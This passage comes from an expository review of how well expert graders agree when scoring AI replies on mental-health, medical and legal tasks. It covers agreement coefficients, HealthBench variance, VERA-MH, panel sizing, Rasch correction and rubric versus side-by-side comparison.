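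Jafari and colleagues' own ICC suggests that something similar happened on boundaries. It is tiny but positive (confidence interval 0.051 to 0.123), and an ICC is positive only if graders' scores tend to rise and fall together. So the psychiatrists agreed slightly about which answers handled boundaries better, but used very different parts of the scale. A consistency ICC, which ignores differences in how severely graders score, would show how well they agreed on the ranking, but the paper reports only the agreement form.

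They also point out that C gave a 2 on boundaries to 163 of the 170 answers that A had scored 4 (96%). But C gave a 2 to 332 of all 360 answers (92%), including 169 of the 190 that A had not scored 4 (89%). If C's scores had been unrelated to A's, about 157 of the 170 would still have received a 2, so the 96% reflects little more than how often C gave that score. A grader who gives nearly every answer the same score barely ranks them, and this alone would keep the ICC low however well A and B agreed.

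The harm scores raise a different problem, because the paper describes the scales inconsistently. In the methods section, 1 is the worst score and 5 the best on every factor. The appendix rubric is consistent with this, since a 1 for severity means that death or irreversible harm is likely and a 5 means no foreseeable harm. But in the results, Jafari and colleagues treat higher harm scores as more harm. They infer from C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 that C found the answers both more dangerous and less therapeutic than the others did, and they take this as a sign of one coherent framework.

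By the rubric, C's scores mean the opposite. C thought the answers were safer than the other two psychiatrists did, but also less empathetic and worse on boundaries. The graders almost certainly followed the rubric, since its full descriptions appeared beside every answer. The reversed reading would mean C thought nearly every answer from four leading models was likely to kill or gravely injure someone, and nothing in C's interview suggests that.

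This removes the pattern that Jafari and colleagues offered as evidence of a unified framework. C's scores could still be coherent, since a psychiatrist can reasonably find a reply harmless, cold and unclear about its limits. But the harm scores also complicate the three outlooks, because B, whose main concern was engagement, found the most harm, while A, the "safety-first" psychiatrist, found less. The explanation offered for A's generous scores is that A passed harmless answers, but the "safety-first" label would have explained strict harm scores at least as well.

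Some of the disagreement may come from how the experts score rather than from their principles. Expert B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.901, compared with 0.397 for A and 0.051 for C. Jafari and colleagues think this shows that the experts have different ideas of how the factors relate. For B, a halo effect is a simpler explanation, because a reply's warmth has no obvious bearing on whether it contains a disclaimer.

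### What the interviews establish

The interviews are better evidence than the coefficients, at least on boundaries. C said a reply earned a high grade only if it reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and was surprised that so few did. C's scores fit this account closely, since the 28 answers that did not get a 2 averaged about 3.6, so C was in effect applying a yes-or-no test. A accepted any reply that did not claim to be therapy and that suggested professional help. Both rules are defensible and both psychiatrists could explain them, so neither grade was a slip that more care would have corrected.

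The wording of the rubric made the conflict worse, however. Level 2 reads "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and level 4 asks for a clear statement of the AI's role and a referral where needed. A reply that refers the user to a professional, doesn't overstep and contains no disclaimer fits neither level. C apparently graded such replies by the missing disclaimer and A by the referral. If the rubric had listed the disclaimer and the referral separately, A and C would probably have agreed about whether each was present. They would still have disagreed about how much a disclaimer matters. That is a dispute about values, but a much narrower one than a dispute between schools of psychiatry.

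The interviews provide weaker evidence for the other seven factors. They took place after the grading, and the interview guide included a question about why a psychiatrist's ratings had differed from the others'. Most people will give a reason when asked that, whether or not it guided them at the time. Jafari and colleagues also acknowledge that the graders' prior views on using AI for mental health support shaped their scores.

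Three graders cannot show that schools exist, because with one psychiatrist per outlook, we can't separate the effect of the outlook from that of the person. Their training doesn't clearly divide them either. A and C both specialise in children and adolescents, yet their average scores were the furthest apart, and all three list a biopsychosocial orientation and cognitive behavioural therapy. A proper test would recruit several psychiatrists from each school and check whether they agreed more with one another than with outsiders. The result is hard to predict. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), a paper on moral judgments of texts, cites research in which models that accounted for graders' identities often improved by learning individual habits, not patterns shared by a demographic group. Clinical schools may well be more cohesive than demographic groups, but that claim would need evidence.

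No psychiatrist graded the same answer twice, so readers cannot tell a psychiatrist's considered reaction to an answer from a slip. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge the small panel and the lack of repeats, and they call their result an existence proof that needs replication with other panels.

Experts have agreed much more on other tasks in the same field. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts coded sixty emotional-support replies for how much each one soothed, reframed or endorsed. Kappa was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing, though with so few replies the last figure could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. Identifying what a reply does is probably easier than judging whether it was the right thing to do. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement about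 replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, the condition that most divided Jafari's panel. Clinicians helped write the criteria in that study, but the raters were not domain experts, so the result shows that people can apply the criteria consistently, but not that psychiatrists would accept the ratings. Bentley and colleagues had clinicians rate how chatbots handled suicide risk for a safety test called VERA-MH, and those clinicians agreed much more than Jafari's panel did.

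### Keeping the disagreement in the data

Some researchers would preserve graders' disagreement whether or not schools of practice explain it. The idea comes from data labelling, where people tag texts or images to train AI models. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked people to identify the medical relation in a sentence. Everyone agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expressed treatment. They disagreed about a sentence on using DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were scarce. The second sentence is vaguer, and the spread of answers measured that vagueness rather than carelessness among the labellers.

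Aroyo and Welty found that stricter guidelines removed disagreement without improving quality, because the guidelines forced people to make choices they might not believe in. They proposed recording how many people chose each option. The spread of answers stabilized once about fifteen people had judged each sentence, far more than most expert panels have.

They marked anyone who regularly disagreed with the crowd and agreed with no other individual as a low-quality worker. This rule is sensible in a large crowd, but on a panel of three it could exclude the only member of a legitimate school, which would put C's scores on boundaries at risk.

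Cabitza and colleagues call the general approach perspectivism and distinguish a weak version from a strong one. In the weak version, researchers collect many judgments but reduce them to one label, for example by majority vote. In the strong version, they keep every judgment when training and testing a model. Cabitza and colleagues also list drawbacks, including the expense of recruiting many raters in fields such as medicine. They leave open a central problem: how to tell a legitimate difference of opinion from inattention or error. Without a solution, strong perspectivism would keep the grade of an expert who missed a drug interaction as well as that of an expert who disagreed after careful thought.

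Support for the approach has grown. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on data labelling published between 2020 and 2025, and call the habit of treating disagreement as technical noise a "consensus trap". Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) are more cautious. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, they argue that some assumptions about why people disagree still need attention.

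### When someone has to decide

The obvious objection is that a company must still decide whether to release a model. A range of expert opinions doesn't settle that decision, and refusing to average the grades only delays it.

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) accept that many tasks need a single decision, and propose choosing openly whose judgments count. Their system learns to predict how each individual in a dataset would rate an online comment. A moderator then specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six men and six women from certain backgrounds. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts their votes and reports the median jury's verdict. Sixteen moderators designed juries whose verdicts differed from an ordinary classifier's in about 14% of cases, mostly because the moderators gave more seats to groups that the original data under-represented.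 The verdicts tended to differ on comments that had already divided people.

Gordon and colleagues suggest medical decisions as a future use, but jury learning needs a large pool of graders whose backgrounds are known, and three psychiatrists are too few. People would also argue about which jurors to choose instead of arguing about the grades, and a biased choice would bias the verdict.

Other proposals keep the vote but make it stricter. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in an earlier paper with the same title as the 2023 one, describe a rule that requires at least twelve raters and discards any item without a statistically significant majority. By the usual standard, ten of the twelve would have to agree on a yes-or-no question. With three graders, even a unanimous vote would occur a quarter of the time by chance. But discarding contested items is a poor rule for a safety test. Jafari's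 panel disagreed most about psychosis and suicide, so the test would lose some of the answers that matter most.

Jafari and colleagues would treat disagreement on such answers as a warning and have the chatbot respond more cautiously or pass the conversation to a person. They also want graders to state their clinical framework before they start, so that each score is recorded with the standard behind it. A crisis line could then give more weight to graders whose approach suits its callers. Developers of a general-purpose chatbot can't do this as easily, because they don't know whether the next user will be curious about coping strategies or in danger.

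Keeping the scores separate would also show when the disagreement doesn't matter. If one model beats another by A's, B's and C's standards, the company can choose it without deciding who is right. If a model passes by A's standard but fails by C's because it never mentions that it is an AI, someone has to decide whether it should mention this. Gordon and colleagues warn that companies could use a jury to avoid making such decisions, and insist that whoever deploys the system remains responsible for the result.

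## Where disagreement comes from and what training or larger panels can remove

A company's options for dealing with a divided panel depend on why the graders disagree. Analysts can adjust the scores of graders who are always strict, and vague criteria can be rewritten. The company has fewer options when two physicians read a criterion the same way and still react differently to the same answer. A larger panel will average out momentary reactions, but if the reactions express lasting convictions, it will only show more precisely how common each conviction is among the graders.

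### Physician grades in HealthBench

The largest relevant set of grades comes from HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in May 2025. Physicians read AI replies to health questions and marked whether each reply met a criterion, such as referring the user to emergency care when necessary. Arora and colleagues attributed the physicians' disagreement to many causes, including ambiguous criteria and differences in specialty and risk tolerance, but did not measure how much each contributed.

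Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 marks that 186 physicians gave to 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply judged against one of 34 criteria. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. About 94% of cases had exactly two graders, so a disagreement nearly always means one vote each way.

Arora and colleagues report 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, which seems lower than a 22.5% split rate implies. The gap is probably due to their use of macro F1, which gives equal weight to agreement on "met" and agreement on "not met", so disagreement about the rarer verdict counts for more. A 22.5% split rate and a 77% pass rate produce a macro F1 of about 0.68, within the reported range.

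To find the sources of variation, Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model in which a mark depends on the physician's leniency, the difficulty of the criterion and a residual that covers everything else:

| Component | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physicians were about equally strict. The variance between physicians was 0.0043, which means a typical physician's pass rate was within about seven percentage points of the average. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the split rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few bad graders do not explain the disagreement.

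The 81.8% residual is harder to interpret because it mixes disagreement with real differences between replies. Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the case. If two physicians both notice that a reply fails a criterion that most replies meet, they agree completely, but both marks are far below the average for that criterion, and the model puts the difference in the residual. Borgohain and Mariathas nevertheless treat the residual as noise in physicians' reactions to particular cases, and conclude that the ceiling on agreement is largely structural.

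The split rate allows a rough separation. With marks coded as 1 and 0, the average variance between two physicians' marks on the same case is half the split rate, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.18. Kappa is roughly the share of the total that does not come from disagreement within cases:

$$\kappa \approx 1 - \frac{\text{split rate}/2}{p(1-p)}$$

Here $p$ is the pass rate. The result is between 0.36 and 0.38, depending on how one counts the cases with more than two graders. The same arithmetic divides the variance as follows:

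| Source of variance | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' overall severity | 0.004 | 2% |
| Other disagreement about the same case | 0.108 | 60% |
| Criteria that are easier or harder to meet | 0.029 | 16% |
| Differences between replies that physicians agreed on | 0.040 | 22% |

About a quarter of the residual is agreement. Disagreement is still the largest part of the total, and severity accounts for only about 4% of it.

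The rest could be pattern noise or occasion noise, terms that Borgohain and Mariathas take from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein. Pattern noise is a grader's stable personal reaction to certain cases, and occasion noise is variation in the same grader from one day to the next. If panels mix experts from incompatible schools of thought, most of the disagreement should be pattern noise, though personal quirks would also produce it. If experts share a standard and sometimes make mistakes applying it, occasion noise should be large. The two cannot be separated in HealthBench because no physician graded the same case twice.

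Occasion noise may well be substantial. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-read biopsies they had diagnosed earlier and, for the borderline category of atypia, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that such inconsistency could make up 20% to 40% of the HealthBench residual, but that estimate extrapolates from the hardest category of a different task.

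There is also some sign that physicians apply personal standards to particular criteria. For example, a physician may always read the criterion about hedging more strictly than colleagues do, even if that physician's overall pass rate is average. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for such habits, it accounted for more than half of the criterion component. That is about 8% of all variance, three times the share due to overall severity. The term would not capture a school of practice whose members differ from others only on certain kinds of patient.

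### Borderline answers and missing information

Physicians disagreed more often about middling replies than about clearly good ones. They split on 1.9% of cases where the reply's average pass rate was above 94%, and on 38.5% where it was below half. This relationship is partly circular, because Borgohain and Mariathas calculated the pass rates from the same marks, and a one-to-one split is itself a 50% pass rate. It was weaker but still clear when they excluded the case being examined from the reply's pass rate.

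The most useful result concerns a subset of 8,526 cases in which physicians had agreed, in a separate exercise, on whether the user's question left out something important or was ambiguously worded, and on whether the medicine itself was uncertain.

| Uncertainty in the question | Split rate | Odds of a split, relative to none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
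| Missing or ambiguous information | 28.0% | 2.55 |

If a parent asks about a fever without giving the child's age, one physician might picture a newborn, for whom a fever can be an emergency, and another might picture a six-year-old. They could then grade the reply differently even if they share the same clinical standards.

Medical ambiguity made no difference, which is more surprising. One reason may be that physicians had already agreed, when choosing the labels, that the evidence on these questions was uncertain, so they may also have agreed that a good reply should admit it. Physicians could disagree much more about replies to questions where they dispute whether the evidence is settled.

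If the cases with missing information had split as rarely as the others, the subset would have had about 31% fewer splits. Borgohain and Mariathas call the effect modest because missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in whether a case split, but that figure understates the effect. Whether two particular graders disagree is partly luck, so even a perfect measure of how contested a case is would leave much of the variation unexplained. The 31% estimate assumes that the missing information caused the extra disagreement, but incomplete questions may also attract criteria that are harder to judge, such as whether the reply should have asked for more context. Criteria of that kind had the highest split rate in HealthBench (30%).

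A study with a limited budget could send contested cases to a larger panel if it could identify them in advance, but so far this looks difficult. Borgohain and Mariathas's best predictive model, given one case that split the graders and one that did not, identified the split case 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What the criterion asks graders to judge

In HealthBench, the criterion physicians were applying did little to predict whether they would disagree. Its effect was much clearer in *CQA-Eval*, a smaller study in which Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians to grade answers to 100 real patient questions. Each question had three answers, and three physicians graded each answer. They graded some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time.

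| Criterion | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

These figures use a version of kappa that assumes random marks would be spread evenly over the categories. Like AC1, it gives higher values than ordinary kappa when most marks are the same. The ranges come from two ways of combining the sentence grades.

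How reliable the same six physicians appear therefore depends on what they grade. A physician can check the accuracy of a single sentence against medical knowledge, but its relevance depends on the rest of the answer. Agreement about risks was poor in both formats, probably because graders looking for missing warnings have to decide which warnings the answer should include. The two psychiatrists who disagreed about AI disclaimers in Jafari and colleagues' study were also judging whether something was missing.

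Grading by sentence took nearly twice as long as grading whole answers, at 460 seconds per answer instead of 239. Bologna and colleagues found that grading three sentences per answer gave much the same ratings as grading six, which removes most of the extra time. A study can therefore improve agreement on correctness a good deal by having experts grade sentences instead of whole answers, without recruiting more experts.

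### Six clinicians who mostly agreed about suicide risk

Clinicians agreed with each other much more than Jafari's panel did when they helped test VERA-MH, a safety evaluation of how chatbots handle suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had them rate 90 simulated conversations between an AI model playing a user with a set level of suicide risk and one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3). Three of six clinicians rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot had responded. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82), compared with at most 0.21 for any factor rated by Jafari's panel.

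The rating form explains some of the contrast. The VERA-MH clinicians completed 30 items about specific behaviours, such as whether the chatbot asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts. Fixed rules then converted their answers into a rating of "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant" on each of five dimensions. One serious failing was enough for a rating of "high potential for harm".

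The form also automatically marked the remaining four dimensions "not relevant" if a clinician found no sign of suicide risk in the user's messages. This gating can inflate agreement, because one shared decision produces several matching ratings. Bentley and colleagues therefore recalculated alpha without the ratings that gating could have affected, and in a separate check gave more weight to more serious disagreements. The estimates ranged from 0.76 to 0.81, so gating was not responsible for the result.

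A form like this also settles questions of value before the clinicians start rating. Jafari's psychiatrists A and C disagreed about how much it matters if a chatbot never mentions that it is an AI. The VERA-MH rubric lists that omission as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm, so both psychiatrists could apply the rule and give matching ratings even if one of them thought it was wrong. The alpha of 0.77 shows that clinicians can apply this standard consistently, but not that they agree with it. All six raters also worked for Spring Health, a mental health company whose staff helped develop VERA-MH, so they may have been more comfortable with its rules than outsiders would be.

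Another part of the contrast comes from the VERA-MH conversations, which varied widely in quality. Of the ratings, 31% were "best practice", 34% "suboptimal" and 24% "high potential for harm". Pairs of clinicians disagreed on 17% of ratings, but two ratings picked at random from the whole study would have disagreed about 72% of the time. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on about 22% of cases, against 35% for marks picked at random. The raw disagreement rates are therefore fairly close, even though the coefficients are 0.77 and 0.37. Matching is harder with four options than with two, so the VERA-MH clinicians still did better, but the coefficients exaggerate the difference.

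Their remaining disagreements could be severe. In the most common type, 63 of 229, one clinician rated a conversation as best practice and another rated it as having high potential for harm. The rule about single failings makes such disagreements likely, because clinicians who differ only on whether one question about safety was direct enough end up at opposite ends of the scale.

Other panels show how much an agreement coefficient depends on the answers being graded. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), four experienced assessors of counselling sessions had ICCs of 0.77 to 0.85 on sessions that two of them rated. On six sessions set aside for calibration, most of which all four rated, alpha for overall quality was only 0.24, even though the assessors were within one point of each other in 94% of comparisons. Alpha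 was low because the six sessions were so alike, and six is also a small sample.

The same graders can also score one AI model's answers more reliably than another's. In *Optimizing Small Local Language Models for Culturally Competent Mental Health Counseling*, the reliability of psychiatrists' averaged scores for cultural appropriateness was 0.211 for GPT-4o's replies and 0.575 for those of a locally adapted model. A reliability coefficient measured on one model's answers may therefore not hold for another's.

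### What calibration can remove

Before rating began, the VERA-MH clinicians received training and calibrated their ratings. After each batch of 30 conversations, Bentley and colleagues measured agreement and gave the clinicians general feedback. Alpha was 0.81 after the first batch, 0.78 after two and 0.77 after all three. The check-ins may have prevented a larger decline, but the study had no comparison group without them, so it can't show whether they did.

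Calibration works best for correcting misunderstandings about the scale. Jafari's psychiatrists still used the boundaries scale very differently after their practice session, and a check after the first thirty answers would have revealed the difference. They could then have discussed it and agreed on a common rule about disclaimers, which would have raised agreement whether or not anyone changed their mind.

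Long training does not guarantee agreement. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, describe earlier research on coders of motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a client's own reasons for change. After 39 to 40 hours of instruction and practice, those coders still reached only fair agreement on some dimensions. Kiuchi and colleagues chose not to calibrate their own panel, partly because few projects would have the resources to train a dedicated team each time.

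For expert grading, *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on the continual training of AI models, recommends checking the guidelines for gaps before a calibration round, then having experts grade independently before discussing their grades. If they discuss first, a confident colleague can create agreement that has little to do with the answers. The report also recommends that experts reconcile only selected cases after the full round. This advice is sensible, but it rests more on reasoning about each step than on a trial of the whole sequence.

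### How many graders a panel needs

When training leaves a lot of disagreement, the usual remedy is a larger panel. Rearranging the Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of graders $m$ whose mean score would have reliability $R$, if one grader has reliability $r$:

$$m = \frac{R}{1-R} \times \frac{1-r}{r}$$

The first fraction is 3 for a target of 0.75, which is excellent by a common guideline, and 9 for a target of 0.90. The table rounds up to whole graders and uses kappa and alpha as rough substitutes for the ICC.

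| Panel | One grader | Mean of three | Graders for 0.75 | Graders for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari's psychiatrists, boundaries | 0.087 | 0.22 | 32 | 95 |
| Jafari's psychiatrists, all factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.52 | 9 | 25 |
| HealthBench physicians | 0.37 | 0.64 | 6 | 16 |
| German school counselling experts | 0.53 | 0.77 | 3 | 8 |
| VERA-MH clinicians | 0.77 | 0.91 | 1 | 3 |

The usual panel of two or three experts is enough only in the last two rows of the table. Nine psychiatrists may also be too few for Jafari's rubric, because six of its eight factors had an ICC below the pooled ICC.

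Kiuchi and colleagues used one of the larger panels, with 15 counselling experts rating 18 Japanese-language sessions in which AI models played both counsellor and client. On four of the five scales, the ICC for a single expert's scores was between 0.20 and 0.26, about as low as in Jafari's study. For scores averaged across the panel, the reported ICC was 0.79 to 0.84.

Those averages are somewhat too high. They match what the formula gives for fifteen graders, but each session had only eight to ten. For nine graders the formula gives 0.69 to 0.76, which is still much higher than for one. Kiuchi and colleagues warn that their averaged figures do not directly describe the mean scores they used.

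Averaging barely helped on the fifth scale, which measured how well the counsellor softened "sustain talk", a client's arguments for staying the same. The ICC for a single expert was 0.03, and by the formula, reaching 0.75 would take 97 experts. But the simulated clients rarely resisted, so the counsellors had little sustain talk to soften, and using clients who resisted more would improve this scale more than adding experts would.

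### What averaging leaves behind

The formula assumes that graders' errors are independent. Suppose every grader's score for an answer is its true quality plus a bias $b$ that all graders share plus a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error of the mean of $m$ graders is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

If graders share a bias of half a point and each has a random error of 0.8 points, the typical error in their average score is about 0.68 points for three graders, 0.57 for nine and 0.52 for 32. Adding graders reduces only the random error, so the typical error never falls below 0.5.

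The sources of disagreement are easier to see in AI graders because they can grade the same work repeatedly. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve AI models each scored 977 Brazilian school essays three times. Averaging each model's three scores made its results stable but hardly more accurate. Some models were far stricter than others, by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Correlations alone would not have shown this difference in strictness, because all the models followed the human ranking of the essays about equally well.

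Sunkavalli corrected each model's severity using a set of essays with known human scores. In the worst case, this reduced the share of essays that were wrongly failed from 56% to 10%. Between 30 and 100 such essays were enough for most of the gain. For professional advice, the reference scores would have to come from another panel, and any bias in that panel would carry over into the corrected grades.

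### Separating severity from quality

In large projects, graders usually divide the work, so a model may do badly only because it drew strict graders. Many-facet Rasch models correct for this by estimating severity and quality together. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use this version:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \rho - \tau_k$$

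The left side is the log odds that a grader gives score $k$ instead of the score just below it. $\theta$ is the quality of the answer, $\delta$ the difficulty of the criterion, $\rho$ the grader's severity and $\tau_k$ the height of that step on the scale. In their version, the steps can differ between graders, which helps identify graders who avoid the extreme scores.

Suppose an answer has a quality of 1, and the criterion and the step are both 0. A grader of average severity ($\rho = 0$) chooses the higher of the two scores with odds of $e^{1}$, or 73% of the time. A grader with a severity of 1.5 does so with odds of $e^{-0.5}$, or 38% of the time. Once the model has estimated from other answers that this grader is strict, a low score from them is weaker evidence of a poor answer.

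A statistical model can estimate how severe each grader is only if graders score some of the same answers. If graders A and B score only one chatbot and C and D only another, a higher average for the first chatbot could mean better answers or more lenient graders, and no calculation can separate the two. If all four also score a common batch, their severity can be compared. The overlap can be indirect, so A and C can be compared if each shares some answers with B. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five ratings per answer, as well as such links across the whole project.

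Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the method to an OpenAI dataset in which 15 trained raters scored news summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI models. A model called T5 had the highest raw average, but two models trained on human feedback overtook it after the adjustment. They conclude that raw scores misrepresented the models, partly because harsh raters had scored some of them.

The new ranking is less secure than that conclusion implies. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so every source should have had a similar mix of strict and lenient raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a separate model for each source because a joint model did not work. Scores from separate models may not share a zero point. They describe the analysis as a proof of concept.

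Even a well-fitted Rasch model removes only the disagreement that comes from some graders being stricter than others. The model assumes that all graders place answers on the same scale of quality. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that under the Rasch approach, researchers should treat poor fit as information about the graders, the criteria or the quality being measured, rather than adjust the model. Researchers can test the two views of expert panels by examining the disagreement left after correcting for severity. That disagreement should look random if experts share a standard, but cluster if they belong to schools, with members of one school favouring the same answers.

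### Planning a panel with a generalizability study

A generalizability study divides the variance further and uses the result to plan the next round of grading. Its starting point is a decision about what the grades are for. The ICC usually treats the answer as the thing measured, but a company choosing between chatbots wants to measure the chatbot. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) takes that approach to AI evaluation. If $n_i$ questions go to every chatbot and the same $n_j$ graders score all the answers, the error variance of a chatbot's mean score, relative to the other chatbots, is

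$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{chatbot} \times \text{question}}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{chatbot} \times \text{grader}}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{remainder}}}{n_i n_j}$$

The first term arises because chatbots do better on some questions than on others. The second arises because graders have preferences, such as a psychiatrist's dislike of one chatbot's manner, and adding more questions does not reduce it.

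In an invented example, questions contribute a variance of 0.30, graders' tastes 0.05, and everything else 0.60. With 90 questions and three graders, the standard error is 0.15 points. Using ten times as many questions reduces it only to 0.13, while using nine graders on the original 90 questions reduces it to 0.10. If graders' tastes added no variance, the extra questions would reduce the error more than the extra graders.

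How much each source contributes to disagreement depends on the task. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), a study of school essays, reports a reliability of 0.81 with two human raters and two writing tasks per student, and finds that adding tasks clearly improves it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends running a small pilot before the full study to find where the variance comes from.

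A pilot for expert grading should have graders score a sample of the answers again some weeks later, which HealthBench and Jafari's study did not do. The differences between a grader's two scores measure momentary lapses of attention. Any disagreement between graders beyond that level reflects lasting differences in their views.

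## Rubric scores or side-by-side comparisons

Researchers planning a panel must also decide whether graders will score each answer against a rubric or choose between two answers. This decision affects how closely graders agree and which qualities count in the result. Yang and colleagues, who created JudgmentBench to compare the two methods, say evaluators rarely justify this decision.

Graders using a rubric have to give reasons for their scores. If a memo on the Anti-Kickback Statute scores 7 out of 12, the developer can see where it lost points and ask a second lawyer to check those deductions. A rubric also limits a grader's discretion, since a lawyer who dislikes bullet points can't deduct marks for them unless a criterion mentions format. If experts hold different standards, their scores on separate criteria show what they disagree about.

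Comparisons can hide that kind of disagreement. Suppose three psychiatrists compare replies A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each reply wins three of its six comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same strength. It would do the same if the psychiatrists had chosen by coin toss and each reply had won half its comparisons.

The argument for comparisons goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people distinguish two things more reliably than they put a value on one. A grader's strictness also matters less, because a strict grader and a lenient one can both pick the better of two memos. A lawyer comparing memos can also reward a quality that nobody thought to put in a rubric, such as anticipating the question a client's board will ask next. But the lawyer can also favor a memo for its polished layout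 rather than its advice.

Most experience with side-by-side comparisons comes from education. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons, about three-quarters of them from education research. To estimate reliability, they split the judges into two random groups, scored the items from each group's choices and correlated the two sets of scores. The median correlation was 0.79, which understates the reliability of a full panel because each group supplies only half the judgments. They concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough.

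Kinnear and colleagues also found that reliability is overstated when software picks each new pair based on judges' earlier choices. On a second measure, which compares the spread of the scores with their estimated error, these adaptive sessions averaged 0.92, while others with similar numbers of comparisons averaged 0.85. Three studies in which members of the public tasted coffee, ice cream or pizza scored below 0.80 on that measure, despite having more than 100 comparisons per item. Kinnear and colleagues suggest that the tasters liked different things. If judges would rank the items differently, more comparisons will not produce a dependable ranking.

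### Fifty-one lawyers and thirty legal tasks

To compare the two methods fairly, Yang and colleagues needed a measure of quality that didn't depend on either, so they created documents that were meant to differ in quality. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents for 30 tasks, with instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate on six dimensions, including depth of analysis, precision and willingness to take a position. They generated 50 versions for each task and level, and judged each method by how closely it recovered the intended order.

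Fifty-one lawyers took part, with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large US firms, and the other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a data company. For each task, a lawyer received one document from each level and either scored all three with the task's rubric or compared the three possible pairs. The lawyers switched methods from one task to the next and never used both on the same task.

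| | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judgments | 1,539 | 1,530 |
| Single judgments favouring the higher level | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Tasks with good ranked above intermediate, after pooling | 60% | 93% |
| Tasks with excellent ranked above good, after pooling | 53% | 83% |
| Tasks with excellent ranked above intermediate, after pooling | 57% | 97% |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.150 | 0.908 |
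| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Side-by-side comparisons did better than rubric scores on every measure, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the measure. Comparisons were nearly perfect by rank correlation, which showed rubric scores to be almost useless. On single judgments, the gap was under 13 percentage points.

Part of the contrast comes from the scales. On average, guessing gives a rank correlation of 0 but a success rate of 50%. Rescaling the success rates so that guessing is 0 and perfection is 1 gives 0.34 for comparisons and 0.08 for rubrics. That gap of 0.25 is still only a third of the gap in rank correlation.

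Pooling explains most of the rest. The 1,530 comparisons cover 30 tasks with three pairs of levels each, which makes 17 comparisons per pair. If each lawyer independently favours the higher level with probability $p$, a majority of 17 favours it with probability

$$P = \sum_{k=9}^{17} \binom{17}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{17-k}$$

For $p$ = 0.669 this is 93%, and for $p$ = 0.542 it is 64%. Pooling therefore turns a modest individual advantage into near certainty, while a very slight one remains unreliable. The actual figures, averaged over the three pairs of levels, were 91% and 57%. (The rubric figure comes from average scores instead of votes, so the formula is only a rough guide to it.)

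The rank correlation is also coarse because each task has only three levels to rank. Without ties, it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Swapping two neighbouring levels in a correct ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.5, so a few more swaps across the 30 tasks noticeably lower the average.

A developer comparing two prompts for writing memos can pool many judgments and rely on the resulting ranking much more than on any one lawyer's opinion. A client who asks one lawyer to compare two memos, however, should expect that lawyer to pick the one from the higher level only about two times in three.

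### Agreement and time

Yang and colleagues also checked whether lawyers made the same choices as one another. On average, a lawyer agreed 66.2% of the time with the majority of the other lawyers who had compared the same two levels. This figure largely repeats the 66.9% success rate, so it adds little separate evidence of agreement. The majority nearly always favoured the higher level, so a lawyer who chose that level would nearly always match the majority.

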